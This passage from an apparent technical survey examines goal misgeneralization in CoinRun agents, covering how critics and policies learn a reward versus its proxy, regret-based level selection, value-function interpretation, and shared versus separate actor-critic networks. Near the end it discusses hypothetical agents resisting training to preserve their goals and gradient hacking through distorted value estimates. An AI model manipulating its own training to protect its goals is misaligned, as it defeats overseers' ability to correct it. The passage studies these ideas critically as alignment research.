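The critic is most likely to learn the reward rather than its proxy if the proxy sometimes fails during training. The critic then makes a prediction error each time the agent encounters a failure, but training changes the policy in response only if another action would have earned more.

The difference is clearest in a level with a wall at the end and no coin. A critic that relies on the wall predicts a return of about 10 there, but the actual return is 0, so regression lowers its estimate. Every action earns nothing, so the true advantages are all zero, and the expected policy update is also zero apart from temporary errors introduced by bootstrapping. Including such levels in training could therefore teach the critic to check for the coin while the policy just kept running right.

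Abdel Sadek and colleagues would class this level as non-distinguishing, meaning that every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. This holds because every policy is optimal when nothing earns reward. Data can therefore correct a critic even when they are useless for correcting a policy. Even so, the critic might learn only that a coin *beside a wall* is valuable, since it would never have seen one elsewhere.

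If the coin is present but away from the agent's usual path, the policy can learn something too, though often slowly. Suppose that in some state going for the coin earns 10, running past it earns 0, and the policy chooses the coin with probability $p$. The expected gradient on the logit for going for the coin is $10\,p(1-p)$, which is 2.5 when the actions are equally likely but only about 0.1 when the agent goes for the coin 1% of the time. The gradient is small because the policy has to try the better action before it can learn from it, and it rarely does. The critic can learn from the failure alone, since its estimate falls when the agent reaches the wall and gets no reward.

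A policy that ignores stray coins also limits the critic's training data. The data then contain walls without coins but hardly any cases where a coin away from a wall leads to a reward. In the linear example, if 1% of examples show the wall alone and none show the coin alone, the correct weights are still 10 and 0. But learning along the slow direction becomes about 400 times slower than along the fast one, roughly double the earlier ratio.

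The critic can learn the true feature before the policy does, or even if the policy never does. But this requires training levels where the reward and its proxy differ, and the original CoinRun levels had none.

### Randomizing the coin in some training levels

Langosco and colleagues tested how mismatches affect behavior by training a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of its levels. They measured capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, on each agent's own training levels. They measured goal misgeneralization, in which the agent missed the coin but reached the end, on levels with randomly placed coins.

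The large improvement at a share of just 2% is consistent with the slow learning implied by the arithmetic above, because training was long. The listed settings imply at least 70,000 parameter updates. The policy also had room to improve on the randomized levels, since in many of them the agent could get the coin only by changing its route or stopping for it.

The experiment measured where the agents went, not what their critics predicted, so it doesn't show that randomizing 2% of levels also fixes the critic. The critic might have switched from the wall to the coin before the policy did, after it, or not at all. When Langosco and colleagues examined a CoinRun critic, the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The 2% threshold also doesn't seem to be general, because in a maze game their agents kept relying on the reward's usual location until its position varied over quite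 a large area.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for a method that would work even when distinguishing levels are rare. Ordinary training maximizes average return over a fixed mix of levels, and their first theorem, described earlier, shows that a policy can pursue the proxy and still count as nearly optimal by that measure. Their alternative objective, minimax expected regret, is based on the gap between a policy's expected return on a level and the best achievable return there, which is called regret. An adversary chooses the mix of levels with the highest regret for the current policy, and the policy is trained to minimize that worst-case regret.

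Their second theorem states that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on this objective is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable return in deployment, for any mix of the specified levels. The argument is simple when the policy can observe the whole level. Some policy is then optimal on every level and has zero regret, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix, including the one used in deployment. A policy that ignored the true goal would have high regret on distinguishing levels, and the adversary would choose those levels.

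The practical methods only approximate this guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid-world games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training misgeneralized until the share reached about 10% in two games and about 1% in the third. In one of the harder games, where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner of a maze, every regret-based method they tried generalized correctly at 1%. With exact regret figures, their most flexible adversary, which also edited existing levels to make new ones, prevented misgeneralization at every nonzero share they tested in all three games.

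Calculating the best achievable return exactly requires solving each level, which is rarely possible outside such games. When the adversary had to estimate that return from the agent's own past results, training with it worked less well than ordinary training in the most complex game. If an agent seldom earns a high return on a level, its results provide little evidence that a high return was possible. The method also assumes that levels that distinguish the reward from its proxy can be found or generated, and that the reward is correct on them.

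The theorems concern the policy and guarantee nothing about the critic. But choosing high-regret levels also gives the critic more mismatches to learn from. In the linear example, raising each kind of mismatch from 1% to 10% of the data cuts the ratio of learning speeds from 197 to 17. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could use a value network's predictions to estimate regret. That network would need to be checked for the same proxy, because a critic that assigned no value to a stray coin could miss the levels the adversary needs to find.

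### Learning several reward hypotheses

Another response to underdetermination is to keep more than one explanation of the reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the usual *CoinRun* levels, with the coin at the right, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and no reward information. An algorithm called ACE compared images from the new levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

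They used the candidates in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of both. For a second agent, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the right one, which supplied a single bit of information. That agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

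| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

The standard agent's small lead over the simple rule probably comes from avoiding monsters and pits, since it ran past coins and kept jumping against the far wall. In the same situation, the agent with human feedback went back for the coin, but it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Because ACE is proprietary, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the gain depends on details of the algorithm.

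These candidates are reward functions, which score what has just happened, whereas a critic predicts the rewards still to come. But the same ambiguity applies to an ordinary critic, and its output doesn't show it. The linear critic with weights of 5 and 5 gives one number for a coin in the open, even though 0 or 10 would have fit the training data equally well. A researcher could detect the ambiguity by comparing two critics that both fit the data but disagree about that state, and could use the disagreement to decide which levels to add to training.

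## What a value estimate forecasts

A critic that has learned exactly what earns reward can correctly give a low value to the state its agent is heading for. *Policies and Value Function*, a set of university lecture notes, describes a state's value as the total reward an agent should expect if it starts there and follows a given policy from then on. This value doesn't measure how strongly the policy steers toward the state. If a policy pursues something that earns nothing, a perfect critic will predict a return of zero while the agent heads toward it.

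### A corridor with one coin

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of 11 cells, numbered 0 to 10, with a discount factor of 0.9. It receives a reward of 10 the first time it enters the coin's cell, and the episode ends when it reaches cell 10. In training the coin was always in cell 10, and the agent learned to move right from every cell.

Now put the agent in cell 6 and the coin in cell 3. At least three numbers could claim to be the value of this state:

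- The on-policy value is the return this policy will actually collect. It is 0, because the agent walks away from the coin.
- The optimal value, $V^*$, is the return the best possible policy would collect. That policy enters cell 3 on its third step, so the value is $10 \times 0.9^2 = 8.1$.
- The proxy value is what the present policy would collect if the 10 were paid for reaching cell 10 instead. The agent gets there on its fourth step, so the value is $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$.

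The third number is closest to what people mean when they ask how much the agent "wants" to be where it is. But no such reward exists, and an accurate critic outputs 0. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from that 0 that the agent had no goal here.

With the coin in cell 8, the three values are 9, 9 and 7.29. The agent now picks up the coin on its way to the end. An accurate estimate rises from 9 to 10 as the agent steps from cell 6 to cell 7, then drops to 0 once it has the coin. The policy would have made the same moves in an empty corridor, so the rise doesn't show that the agent is seeking the coin.

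### Why one reading settles little

The table gives the predictions for an agent in cell 6 as the coin moves.

| Coin's cell | True reward, actual policy | True reward, best policy | Proxy reward, actual policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.90 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.10 | 7.29 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 7.29 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 7.29 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 7.29 |
| 10 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 |

A reading of 7.29 with the coin in cell 10 fits every column, and a reading of 9 with the coin in cell 8 rules out only the proxy. Even a reading of 0 with the coin in cell 3 is ambiguous, since a critic might output near 0 for any picture unlike its training data. A critic that averaged the last two columns would be even harder to identify, because it would output about 7.7 with the coin in cell 3, which is within half a point of both.

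The pattern across positions is much more informative. The on-policy forecast is 0 for every coin behind the agent, jumps to 10 for a coin just ahead, and declines as the coin gets farther ahead. The optimal value declines equally with distance on both sides of the agent, and the proxy value is flat. These shapes stay recognizable even if the critic's outputs are on an unknown scale, as happens when a training program rescales rewards. The flat shape would fit the CoinRun critic mentioned earlier, which didn't seem to respond to the coin.

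Moving the agent gives a further check. As it walks from cell 4 to cell 9 while the coin stays in cell 3, the on-policy forecast stays at 0, the optimal value falls from 10 to 5.9, and the proxy value rises from 5.9 to 10.

### The policy behind the forecast

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an accurate critic has to work out both what earns a high reward and how the policy will behave. An ordinary critic learns both from the same returns, so its estimates depend on assumptions about the policy that produced its data.

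Suppose the critic in the corridor learned to respond to the coin's distance. Every training episode ended at the coin, so a coin $d$ steps away was always worth $10 \times 0.9^{d-1}$. With the coin in cell 3, this critic outputs 8.1. This matches the optimal column, even though the critic never computed a best policy, because it extrapolates from episodes in which the agent always reached the coin. The estimate correctly gives the return the agent would get by going to the coin, which is not what the agent will do next.

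The claim that the critic may "keep tracking the true reward" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the critic outputs 8.1 here, because a coin is present and coins give reward, or that it outputs 0, because this agent won't collect the coin. An auditor who wants to learn from the critic's estimates that the coin is rewarded needs the 8.1, but 8.1 is a bad forecast of the reward this agent will get. More training on such levels would remove it. Each time the agent left the coin behind and finished with no reward, regression would pull the estimate toward 0, until it no longer showed that the coin was worth anything.

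An experiment with language models gives some idea of how much the policy matters. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to estimate the probability that a particular 8-billion-parameter model would correctly finish a partly written solution to a math problem. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164. It fell to 0.129 when the prompt gave the smaller model's size and average success rate and asked GPT-5 to infer its abilities from the partial solution. A critic built from an 8-billion-parameter model and trained on the results of the model it was judging had errors of 0.058 and 0.051 in the same two conditions. Shan and colleagues attribute GPT-5's larger errors to the need to predict a specific policy. That seems plausible, although a short description of the policy closed only about a third of the gap between GPT-5 and the trained critic.

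### Giving the critic the policy as an input

Critics that take the policy as an input were first proposed because a changing policy is hard to track, according to Bai, Han and colleagues (2025) in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*. *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function* (2020) writes such a function as $\mathbb{V}(s,\pi) = v^\pi(s)$, so one function covers many policies.

For the corridor with the coin in cell 3, an accurate function of this kind would output 0 for the agent's actual policy, which always moves right, and 8.1 for a policy that goes to the coin. The difference between the outputs would show that the coin gives reward, and the 0 would show that the actual policy doesn't collect it. An ordinary critic outputs only one number, so it can't represent these two facts separately.

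The value function needs the policy as input in a usable form. In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States*, Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) worked with policy networks of about 70,000 parameters, too many to feed in directly. Their value function instead learned a set of "probing states" and used the policy's actions in those states to predict its return. They compare this to a teacher who learns both which questions to ask and how to score the answers. For two simulated robots, a near-optimal policy's actions in three and five learned states, respectively, were enough to clone its behavior.

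Such a function can also generalize beyond the policies in its data. In another test, Faccio and colleagues treated image classifiers as policies and trained a value function on randomly initialized networks that recognized at most 12% of handwritten digits. When they adjusted a new network to raise the value function's prediction, that network recognized about 65% of them.

Language models allow a more direct approach. Manvi and colleagues show the critic other attempts by the same policy at the same problem, along with their rewards, and find that its estimates improve when they include more attempts.

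None of this removes the ambiguity between the coin and the wall. A picture with the coin behind the agent would be a good probing state, because the policy's action there would show whether it pursues the coin or the wall. But if every training corridor has its coin in cell 10, that action has no bearing on any return in the data, so nothing in training favors selecting that state.

### Recovering the reward from the values

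Values can show where the reward is if one compares neighboring states. When the estimates are accurate for the current policy, the TD error is zero on average. In a corridor without randomness, this means that along the policy's path

$$r = V(s) - \gamma V(s').$$

With the coin in cell 8, an accurate critic gives cells 6 and 7 values of 9 and 10, and gives cell 8 a value of 0 once the agent has the coin. The step from 6 to 7 therefore has a reward of $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$, and the step from 7 to 8 has a reward of $10 - 0 = 10$. Cell 7 has a high value only because of the reward on the next step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how systems that learn a reward function from people tend to confuse value with reward, attributing high reward to states from which a person merely expects reward later.

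The same subtraction would identify a critic that had learned the proxy. Its values for cells 6 to 9 are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, so the recovered reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it is 10.

Away from the policy's path, the formula breaks down. With the coin in cell 3, an accurate critic outputs 0 for cell 4, and also for cell 3 once the agent has the coin. The step from cell 4 to cell 3 therefore seems to earn $0 - 0.9 \times 0 = 0$, when it really earns 10. The value of cell 4 describes an agent that goes right from there. Recovering the reward for a step the policy wouldn't take requires an action value. Bai and colleagues define it as $Q_\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s')]$, which rearranges to

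$$r(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s')].$$

The action value of moving left from cell 4 is 10, and the recovered reward is correct. But the critic in a standard PPO agent estimates only state values, and an action-value critic needs data on the untaken step to estimate its value reliably.

The formula also gives wrong rewards when the critic's estimates don't match the agent's actual policy. When the coin is in cell 3, the critic that responds to the coin's distance assigns values of 8.1 to cell 6 and 7.29 to cell 7. If the agent moves right from cell 6 to cell 7, the formula gives $8.1 - 0.9 \times 7.29$, or about 1.54, for a step that earns nothing. If it moves left to the coin instead, the formula correctly gives 0, 0 and then 10 for the three steps. The estimates fit an agent that goes to the coin, but this agent doesn't go to it.

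In states that training never covered, there may be no correct reward to recover. The formula still returns a number, and any set of values is consistent with the rewards calculated from it. Even where the true rewards are known, comparing them with the recovered ones is a weak check on the values. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues find in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that the mismatch between the two sides of the value equation is only weakly related to the error in the values, because errors on the two sides can cancel. For example, if a critic overestimates every state by 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.999, the recovered reward is off by only 0.005 per step until the episode ends.

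Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *$V_0$* that an ordinary critic can do little better than chance on unfamiliar prompts. They measured how often a critic ranked a prompt that a language model would solve above one it would fail, where guessing scores 0.5. Across three models, ordinary critics scored 0.83 to 0.90 over a full training run, but only 0.51 to 0.56 on prompts kept out of all earlier training. A value function that took a record of the policy's past successes and failures as input scored about 0.7 on those prompts.

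The drop isn't always so large. Shan and colleagues tested an ordinary critic outside its training set. Its squared error roughly doubled on one set of math problems but was slightly lower on harder competition problems and on science questions. The lower error doesn't necessarily mean that the critic generalized well to the new problems, because low error may be easier to achieve where the policy nearly always fails.

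### Byrnes and Demski on what a value function should be

Two AI alignment researchers, Steven Byrnes and Abram Demski, disagreed about how closely a value function should resemble the reward. In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), Byrnes imagines a future AI that plans with a learned world model and judges its plans with a learned value function. He warns that this function would differ from the reward function, partly because the two take different inputs. A reward function might check only whether someone is pressing a button, while the value function could assign value to any concept in the AI's world model, including the idea that the universe is infinite. Many value functions would also fit the same history of rewards. For example, an AI penalized for lying might come to disvalue lying itself, or only getting caught.

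In the comments, Demski objected that nobody should want the two functions to be equal, and that a value function should instead correctly predict cumulative reward, given the reward function and the world model.

Byrnes replied that this depends on the design. If a planner simulates long futures and the value function scores each one as a whole, the value function should end up nearly a copy of the reward function. Without such planning, a value function that scores single states or actions should be closer to a forecast of reward under the current policy. Byrnes thought human brains do both. Someone may at first put on their shoes because they picture the candy they are about to buy, but after enough trips the shoes themselves acquire value, and the person no longer needs to picture the candy.

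Demski rejected the idea of a spectrum between reward functions and value functions, and gave the example of an agent rewarded for being high up. At the top of a slide, its reward is high but its value is low, because it will soon be at the bottom. Suppose each time step at the top earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. An agent at the top that is about to slide down for good has a value of 1. An agent at the foot of the ladder that will reach the top on the next time step and stay there earns nothing now but has a value of 9. Demski added that a function that scores imagined futures by the reward they contain is an estimate of the reward function, and that a true value function would also count rewards after the imagined future ends.

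Byrnes accepted the correction and changed the post to compare the value function with the *sum* of rewards. Byrnes and Demski still disagreed about whether the AI should have to learn what the reward function will do. Byrnes thought it would have to, since a reward may depend on something hard to predict, such as whether a person will be pleased. Demski wanted the AI to have direct access to the reward calculation and thought learning it was dangerous, but conceded that writing it by hand was dangerous too.

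They also discussed what would make a value function "aligned". Demski first proposed that it should satisfy the equation used in value iteration, a method for computing the values of the best policy. That equation differs from the one for an on-policy forecast:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V^*(s')\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

If an agent always takes the action its value function favors, the two equations give the same values once the function is correct, because the agent's policy is then the best one. If the policy is trained separately, the values can differ greatly. With the coin in cell 3, the first equation gives 8.1 and the second gives 0. A critic can satisfy the second equation perfectly while the agent walks away from the coin, so an accurate critic doesn't guarantee that the agent is aligned.

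Demski later suggested a looser standard, that the function's predictions should be reliably good and almost never catastrophically wrong. Byrnes proposed an agent that does nothing whenever the expected value of acting is below zero. Its value function could be strange and still be safe, as long as it gave every catastrophic action a negative value. This safeguard wouldn't work in the CoinRun agent, which acts without using its critic.

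## Shared and separate actor and critic networks

The CoinRun agent acts without using its critic, but its policy and critic share a torso, the layers that turn the screen into features. Computing both outputs from the same features doesn't guarantee that they favor the same things. When researchers gave the policy and the critic separate torsos, the two learned noticeably different information.

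### Which losses train which weights

In the shared design, two small output layers, called heads, take the torso's features as input. The policy head outputs action probabilities, and the value head outputs a value estimate. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the policy's loss and the critic's loss. Each loss adjusts its own head, and both adjust the torso. The value head's output therefore shows that the shared torso carries enough information to produce that estimate, but not whether the policy head uses any of that information.

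Sharing also has a drawback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that the features may become good for predicting returns but poor for improving the policy if the critic's loss dominates, and that the critic may become inaccurate if the policy's loss dominates.

When the actor and critic are separate networks, each loss adjusts only its own network. The policy and critic affect each other only through the advantage estimates and the data the policy collects. The critic's estimate comes from features the policy doesn't have, so it is weaker evidence about the policy. An auditor could instead probe the policy's features, as researchers have done with separate networks trained on Pong.

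Studies disagree about how well separate networks perform. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, found that sharing was critical for PPO on Procgen. The usual explanation is that the policy's gradient is too noisy to train the image-processing layers without the critic's loss. But Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that separate networks scored higher, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters. They trained the separate critic for nine passes over each batch and the separate policy for one, while the shared network trained both for three. This may explain the disagreement, since Cobbe and colleagues had found that extra passes help critics but mostly don't help policies.

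Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), the method that Cobbe and colleagues proposed, tries to get the benefits of both designs. It alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, PPO trains separate policy and critic networks. In the auxiliary phase, the program copies value information into the policy's torso by training an extra value head there. It minimizes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\theta(s_t)-\hat V_t)^2\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\big],$$

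where $V_\theta$ is the extra head's estimate and $\hat V_t$ is the same target the critic was trained on. The second term penalizes changes in the action probabilities, so the features can change while the behavior stays roughly the same. By default, an auxiliary phase follows every 32 rounds of policy training and makes six passes over the data stored from them.

A PPG agent therefore produces two value estimates. The program uses the critic's estimate to compute advantages, and uses the extra head only to train the policy's torso. The extra head is more relevant to an auditor because it reads the same features as the policy head. If the two estimates differed for a coin in the open, it would show that the value information in the policy's torso generalizes differently from the critic's.

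Cobbe and colleagues also built a single-network version in which the critic's gradient reaches the torso only during the auxiliary phase, not the policy phase. It worked almost as well as the version with two networks. *DNA* (2022) keeps two networks but copies the value information in a separate third phase, using only the current batch. According to *PPG Reloaded* (2023), PPG's gains come mainly from limiting policy changes and using diverse data, not from training the critic more or copying its information less often.

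*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Moon, Lee and Song, 2022) uses one network and trains its value head only in the auxiliary phase. In the policy phase, a penalty keeps the value estimates from changing. Early in training, the estimates are too low because they lag behind the improving policy, but they catch up later. Value estimates taken partway through training therefore reflect an older policy.

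Moon and colleagues chose this design because critics trained on many levels tend to memorize them. They compared the critic's gradients across states in PPG agents trained on up to 200 levels. When agents were trained on more levels, an update that improved the critic's estimate in one state was less likely to improve its estimate in another. Such a critic may estimate values poorly on an unfamiliar level.

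Some critics can't estimate values on a new level without changes. Liu and colleagues gave their critic a separate head for each training level, so a level outside the training set has no head. This doesn't affect the agent's performance, because they discard the critic after training, but an auditor would have to decide which head to use.

### Two heads that read different features

Heads on one torso can disagree. Suppose, for example, that the torso outputs two features, each 0 or 1. $f_{\text{open}}$ is 1 when there is open space to the right, and $f_{\text{wall}}$ is 1 when the agent is touching a wall. The policy chooses between moving right and staying put, and the log-odds of moving right are $4f_{\text{open}}$. The value head computes $V = 7 + 3f_{\text{wall}}$.

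| Situation | Open space | Wall | Chance of moving right | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partway through a training level | 1 | 0 | 98% | 7 |
| At the end of a training level | 0 | 1 | 50% | 10 |
| New level, with a wall just behind the agent | 1 | 1 | 98% | 10 |

In the new level, the policy almost always moves the agent away from the wall, even though the value estimate drops from 10 to 7 when it does. An auditor who looked only at the value head's output might conclude that the agent was trying to stay by the wall.

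Joint training wouldn't necessarily remove the disagreement. The gradient from the value head to the torso is proportional to that head's weights, so here the critic's loss adjusts only the wall feature. The policy's loss likewise adjusts only the open-space feature. No training level contains both features, so the training rewards provide no evidence of the conflict.

In practice, a shared torso outputs many features, so the actor and critic heads can rely on different ones. If it could output only one, both heads would have to depend on it, and an auditor who knew their weights could often work out one head's output from the other's. Even then, the value estimate could fall as the agent's chance of moving right rose.

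### Why an accurate critic might hurt the policy

The critic often needs information that the policy doesn't. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with Ninja, a Procgen game in which the goal is always to the right. Two levels begin with the same layout but have different backgrounds. A PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.999, the starting values are about 9.76 and 9.51. The best first action is the same in both levels, but an accurate critic has to give them different values, and the background is one of the few clues on the first screen.

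When the actor and critic share a torso, the policy can also use features learned for the critic and may come to depend on them. Raileanu and Fergus trained six PPO agents with shared torsos on each Procgen game, varying the number of training levels from 200 to 10,000. In most games, the agents with larger critic errors scored better on unseen levels. However, the number of training levels could explain this by itself, since more levels make returns harder to memorize and also help the policy generalize.

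The other experiments are more convincing. They used separate policy and value networks, and the policy network had an extra head that predicted advantages, which depend less than values do on how much of the level remains. Averaged across Procgen, this agent scored 162% of standard PPO's result on unseen levels, compared with 152% for PPG, although PPG did better on the training levels. Replacing the advantage head with a value head lowered performance on unseen levels in most games. Predicting values therefore seems to have been part of the problem, even when the critic used for training had its own network.

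### What changes when the networks separate

Garcin and colleagues measured what the features of each torso contain. They used mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information is zero when the two quantities are independent.

They trained PPO, PPG and the method from Moon and colleagues on Procgen, each with shared and with separate torsos. Training used 200 levels per game and 25 million steps. They then collected new episodes on the training levels and estimated four quantities from 4,096 sampled steps. $Z$ is the torso's features at one step, and $Z'$ is its features at the next. The table shows how the quantities change for PPO when the torsos are separate rather than shared.

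| Measure | What it captures | Policy's torso | Critic's torso |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| $I(Z;V)$ | The return from this step on | +37% | +41% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | Which action the agent took between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | Whether two sets of features come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

After separation, the policy's features contained more information about actions and almost none about what would come next, while the critic's features contained more about what would come next and less about actions. The critic's torso also contained more information about which level the agent was in, as the Ninja example would suggest. But the policy's torso gained information about returns, even though the critic's loss no longer reached it.

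In the PPO comparison, the number of training passes changed along with the architecture, so separation may not fully account for these changes. The broad split between action information and value information also appeared in the other two methods, but the drop in level information did not always appear. In PPG, separation slightly raised the share of the available level information that the policy's torso extracted, from 70.0% to 75.5%.

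### Whether one torso can be best for both

Garcin and colleagues argue that a single torso generally can't be optimal for both the actor and the critic. They define an optimal representation as one that allows the lowest possible loss with the fewest distinct feature values.

One example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns a higher reward for correct decisions, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The best policy needs only two feature values, one for "accept" and one for "reject". These values contain no information about which part comes next.

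The critic needs information about how many parts remain. Suppose each correct decision earns 1 and three parts are left. Ignoring discounting, the best policy will earn 3 whether the current part is good or defective, so an optimal critic gives both cases the same features. A policy that received only those features couldn't distinguish good parts from defective ones. Its best option would be to reject every part, which avoids ending the episode early.

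The argument depends on requiring an optimal representation to be as small as possible. A torso that encoded both the correct action and the number of remaining parts could support a perfect policy and a perfect critic, but it wouldn't be optimal by this definition because each head would receive information it didn't need. The conflict matters in practice when the torso is too small to hold everything, or when the policy starts to rely on the extra information. For a large shared torso, the more relevant conclusion is that the two heads benefit from different features.

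### Which value information causes overfitting

Raileanu and Fergus's results suggested that accurate value information in a policy's torso is harmful. Garcin and colleagues' results refine this claim, because their separate PPO policies carried more value information than shared ones and still scored better on both training and unseen levels. PPG also copies a lot of value information into the policy's torso and generalizes well.

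Garcin and colleagues resolve the conflict by splitting the information into two parts:

$$I(Z;V) = I(Z;V\mid L) + \big[I(Z;L) - I(Z;L\mid V)\big].$$

The first term is value information that holds across levels, such as that being close to the goal is good. The bracketed part is value information specific to certain levels, such as that levels with a black background are short. Increasing the level-specific part makes overfitting more likely. In the PPG experiments, copying value information improved performance only when the batches were large and diverse. Such batches should favor information that holds across levels.

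They also give a bound on overfitting. With $n$ training levels, average return on those levels exceeds average return over all levels by at most $\sqrt{2D^2\,I(Z;L)/n}$, where $I(Z;L)$ is the information that the policy's features $Z$ contain about the level $L$, and values are at most $D/2$ in absolute value. This information is at most $\ln n$, which is enough to identify the level. In CoinRun, the maximum value is 10, so $D$ is 20. The bound is then at most about 4.6 points with 200 levels, and about 0.3 with the 100,000 levels that Langosco and colleagues used.

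This bound covers new levels generated in the same way as the training levels, with the coin still at the wall. The CoinRun agents could therefore barely overfit in this sense and still run past a coin in the open. The scores in these Procgen studies have the same limitation, because ordinary CoinRun levels don't separate the coin from the wall.

The mutual information figures don't show which goal a network has learned either. Features that track the wall and features that track the coin could have the same $I(Z;V)$, and a policy's torso can contain information that its head never uses. Garcin and colleagues show that the policy and critic learn different information, which makes it more plausible that they learn different proxies, but the study didn't test for this.

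### How a separate critic still affects the policy

The policy's value information rose by 37% even though the critic's gradient could no longer reach the policy's torso. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The critic's advantage estimates might have trained the torso to extract more value information from each screen, or they might have led the policy to visit situations where the screen contained more of it.

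To tell these apart, they calculated how much of the value information in the agent's observations the policy's features captured. The share was 89.3% with a shared torso and 90.1% with separate ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The policy's torso was no better at extracting value information, so the observations must have contained more of it.

A better policy could also produce this result without the critic's influence, because returns may be easier to predict when the agent fails less often. Another experiment makes it less likely that this fully explains the result. Garcin and colleagues gave only the critic an added objective that pushed its features to reflect differences in value. In most cases, the agent's observations then contained more information about value, even though performance generally got worse.

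They attribute the critic's influence on the policy to its role as a baseline. But a baseline doesn't change the expected update, so the influence more likely comes from bootstrapping and from the effects of noise and clipping over many updates. Their PPO agents used the same $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ as the CoinRun agents, so bootstrapping could matter a good deal. Whatever the mechanism, separating the networks doesn't make the policy independent of the critic, though the critic's influence doesn't necessarily give both networks the same proxy.

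### Ngo's three cases

The AI researcher Richard Ngo considered how network sharing might matter for a more capable agent that tried to protect its goals from further training. The example was an agent that likes seeing dogs. It might try to "tread water" by seeing dogs about as often as its value head predicts, so that its advantages stay near zero and training changes it little. Ngo thought that whether this would work depends on whether the policy and critic have the same goals, and was unsure how to reason about the question. He distinguished three cases:

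- **Separate models.** The critic would most likely recognize treading water as worse than the agent's usual behavior and give it a negative advantage, so training would discourage it.
- **Two copies of one model.** The outcome would depend partly on whether the model's goals refer to itself. Two copies that want dogs to be seen share a goal, but two copies that each want to see dogs themselves don't. It would also depend on how easily the copies could coordinate.
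- **Two heads on shared activations.** The policy and critic might act as one agent with two kinds of output. The value head could then give estimates that didn't match past rewards, if this helped the agent steer its own training.

Gradient hacking is when a model deliberately influences its own training updates. The Procgen experiments provide only indirect evidence about whether this could happen with separate actor and critic models. They show that a separate critic can affect what data the policy collects, but this doesn't require the two networks to share a goal or coordinate. The experiments don't test two copies of a model that already has goals.

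When the actor and critic are two heads on a shared torso, there are good reasons to doubt that a distorted value function would last. The critic's loss would adjust both its head and the torso, pulling the distorted estimates back toward the observed returns. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult*, a post by the AI company Conjecture, argues more generally that gradient descent adjusts every parameter that contributes to the loss, so it would gradually dismantle a gradient-hacking scheme. The post allows an exception for parts of a network that are shielded from the gradient. *Gradient hacking*, a forum post on definitions and examples, suggests that a policy would find it harder to manipulate which of its actions get credit under actor-critic methods than under simpler methods without a critic.

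These arguments are weaker for states the agent doesn't visit, because training can't correct the critic there. If a policy avoids a state, a distorted estimate of that state's value could go uncorrected. This could happen without any plan, as when a policy ignores stray coins.

The experiments with shared torsos offer little support for the idea that the two heads act as one agent. The heads mostly behave like two tasks competing for the same features, and separating them often improves performance. But these are small networks trained to play simple games, with no apparent understanding of their own training, so the experiments can't show what a system capable of Ngo's scenario would do.

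## What the critic's estimates showed in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues tested directly whether a policy and a critic that shared a torso had learned the same goal. They used the PPO agent described earlier, which was trained only on levels with the coin at the end wall. The agent had no memory, so its action probabilities and value estimate both depended only on the current frame.

### Estimates with and without a coin

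For the first test, Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the critic's value estimates for each combination of stage and coin visibility. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else. A visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage.
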